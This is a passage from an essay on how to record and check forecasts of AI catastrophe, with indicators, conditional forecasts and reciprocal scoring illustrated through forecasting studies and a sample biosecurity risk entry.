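That is a small result for so much work (the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it), but much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. However, the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450, a date that no question due in 2030 can test.

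The institute's method is still useful for choosing questions. An indicator is informative if its result would change a forecaster's mind and if she is unsure what the result will be. In one of the institute's examples, someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives an indicator event a 20% chance. She would lower her risk forecast to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. These figures are consistent because they average out to her starting forecast:

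0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

The keepers can run this check on every entry. If an author's figures don't average out, she hasn't yet worked out what she thinks the indicator means.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used interviews with 24 people, most of them experts on AI or existential risk, to write 75 questions as possible indicators. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each would change their forecasts of extinction. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. One of the best was whether AI systems will seriously restrict people's lives, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. It scored 3.55%, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions, on a scale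 where 100% means as informative as learning whether extinction happens.

These scores depend on eight people's guesses about how they would react to news they haven't received. The people who keep a record can test such guesses by asking the same eight again after the indicator resolves.

A 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found an indicator that might settle more of the disagreement between forecasters. It asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029, meaning that *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects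 lasting a month, they gave 20.5% and 18%, which removed most of the disagreement. Beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would have changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected it.

Month-long research projects are therefore a promising indicator of acceleration, though medians from such small groups are unreliable. Acceleration itself would be harder to resolve, because its definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts comparing very different models. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast used a different measure, so it can't settle the question.

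The pilot also asked about extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median estimates were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close this gap.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose a researcher warns that AI will help someone cause an epidemic, governments respond with new rules, and no epidemic comes. Critics will call the warning a false alarm, while the researcher will say it prevented the epidemic. Forecasters already take such responses into account. In the adversarial collaboration, six worried participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

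The keepers can partly address this problem by recording what the author expects with and without a response. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey that asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for both kinds of forecast. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. That rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

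If AI reaches that level and companies and governments adopt both measures, the 0.4% forecast applies and the 1.25% forecast becomes void. Nobody can then confirm the higher figure or hold it against the experts, and a single year without the predicted harm would be almost no evidence for the lower one.

Comparing two conditional forecasts can also mislead readers about what a policy does. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if she is sure masks save lives.

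The same could happen with an emergency law on AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next models are dangerous. If they are, the chance of catastrophe is 10% without the law and 5% with it. If they aren't, the chance is zero. Governments pass the law 80% of the time if the models are dangerous and 10% of the time if they aren't. A forecaster who knew all this would give catastrophe a 3.3% chance if the law passes and 0.5% if it doesn't. Someone comparing these forecasts could conclude that the law makes catastrophe six times as likely, when it actually halves the risk from dangerous models.

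Karger and colleagues would instead ask forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately and that everything else stays the same. This isolates the policy's effect, but the question no longer has an answer anyone can look up.

### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Karger and colleagues designed *reciprocal scoring* for questions like this. They divide forecasters with good track records into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. If everyone expects the other group to research the question honestly, the best way to match its forecast is to do the same.

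A randomized experiment tested the idea on questions whose answers could later be checked. In it, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. The organizers promised one group prizes for accuracy, another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the rest prizes drawn by lot. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a measure that used each person's full range of values, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group but better than the lottery group.

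This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring encourages effort, at least on questions with plenty of data. A second study shows that two groups can still agree closely because they share a mistake. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams had no contact with each other, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order (a correlation of 0.83). But their combined median forecast for deaths that year was 280,000, and the actual figure was almost 379,000.

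Shared mistakes about AI risk are a serious possibility, and nobody can discover them by checking the answer. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its questions about years after 2030, and participants with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of experts, who were only five people, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all experts.

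Hadshar notes that the superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have often discussed forecasts with one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. This weakens any argument that their higher scores are evidence that the risk is low. Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using private information. An employee who had seen alarming results inside an AI company would score worse for including them in a forecast, unless the other group was likely to know about them too. The keepers could use reciprocal scoring to reward careful work on questions that nobody can resolve, but should never combine those scores with scores for accuracy.

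### Risk indicators that have already resolved

In AI Digest's 2025 survey, respondents forecast whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels for its models by the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, 30% that the biological, chemical and nuclear level would rise from medium to high, and 65% that the autonomy level would rise from low to medium. All three rose. A fourth question, on persuasion, became void. The Brier score for the three median forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%, though three related ratings by one company are very little evidence.

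The biological level could rise if a model helped an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave people with basic training enough help to create a threat. Many respondents argued that new kinds of threat would be hard to develop, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met this second condition.

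The experts in the biological-risk survey made a similar error. They said the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect AI to match the team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

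Forecasters erred in the opposite direction on a question about practical work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned the novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Before the results came out, the median prediction of 77 forecasters was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete all three tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

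Those percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. It also tested models that are now well over a year old. Still, the result was far below what the forecasters expected. Virologists were further off, with a median forecast of 40%, compared with 16% for superforecasters. A record needs results from both written tests and laboratory trials, because a model can pass a written test long before it makes a beginner competent in a laboratory.

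The trial also offers a check on whether people change their minds as they say they will. The forecasters' median for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% before they saw the results and 0.2% afterwards. By then AI had already passed the virology test that respondents in an earlier survey had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two surveys used different people and slightly different definitions, so the gap doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent. The keepers would need to ask the same people again to find out.

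A company's own risk rating is a weak measure of harm. Axios reports that OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent "high" for biological risk in July 2025, the same summer that the trial found no significant benefit for novices. The company may have been right to be cautious, since it has to act before anyone gets hurt, but a record could show the same rating for a cautious company as for a dangerous product. In November 2026 OpenAI released *GPT-6 Cyber*, a model for finding security flaws, to approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, up from "High" for an earlier model. The model also found 81 serious flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser, and Mozilla began fixing them. A higher rating can therefore accompany better protection, so the keepers should pair any question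 about ratings with one about damage, such as how many hospitals AI-assisted attacks force to close.

### An entry for a risk prediction

A risk prediction needs the ten fields of an ordinary entry and the additional details below. The example is for a biosecurity researcher who has said that "AI could cause the next pandemic". Its numbers are invented.

| Field | What the author records | Example |
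|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The harm, its size and a date | Someone uses AI's help to make a pathogen that kills at least 100,000 people by the end of 2032: 2%, or 1 in 50 |
| Mechanism | Each step that must happen for the harm to occur | AI makes novices competent in the laboratory; one of them obtains the DNA, makes a virus and releases it |
| Indicator | An earlier event, its probability and the risk after either result | If someone repeats the novice trial by the end of 2028, a 20% chance that at least a quarter of those with AI complete all three tasks. Risk if they do: 5%. If they don't: 1.25% |
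| Conditions | The risk with and without a named response | A 50% chance that the US and the EU both require DNA sellers to screen orders by the end of 2028. Risk if they do: 1%. If they don't: 3% |
| What would count against it | A result that would make the author lower the forecast, and by how much | Fewer than a quarter of novices with AI succeed in the repeated trial; the forecast falls to 1.25% |
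| What would not | Results that people may wrongly cite against it | A year without an epidemic |
| Review | When the keepers will ask again | One month after the trial's results, and every January |

Both pairs of conditional forecasts average to 2%, as they should. These forecasts do not show how much screening would reduce the risk, because governments might introduce screening in response to a new danger. Some authors may not be able to describe the mechanism in public without helping an attacker. They can give the general steps and seal the rest. The 2022 tournament's main questions left out engineered pathogens because its funders worried about helping attackers.

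Suppose 8% of the novices with AI succeed in a repeated trial in 2028. The researcher's 20% forecast then gets a Brier score of 0.04, and her forecast of an epidemic should fall from 2% to 1.25%. If she hasn't changed the epidemic forecast a month later, the keepers should ask her why and publish her answer beside the original entry.
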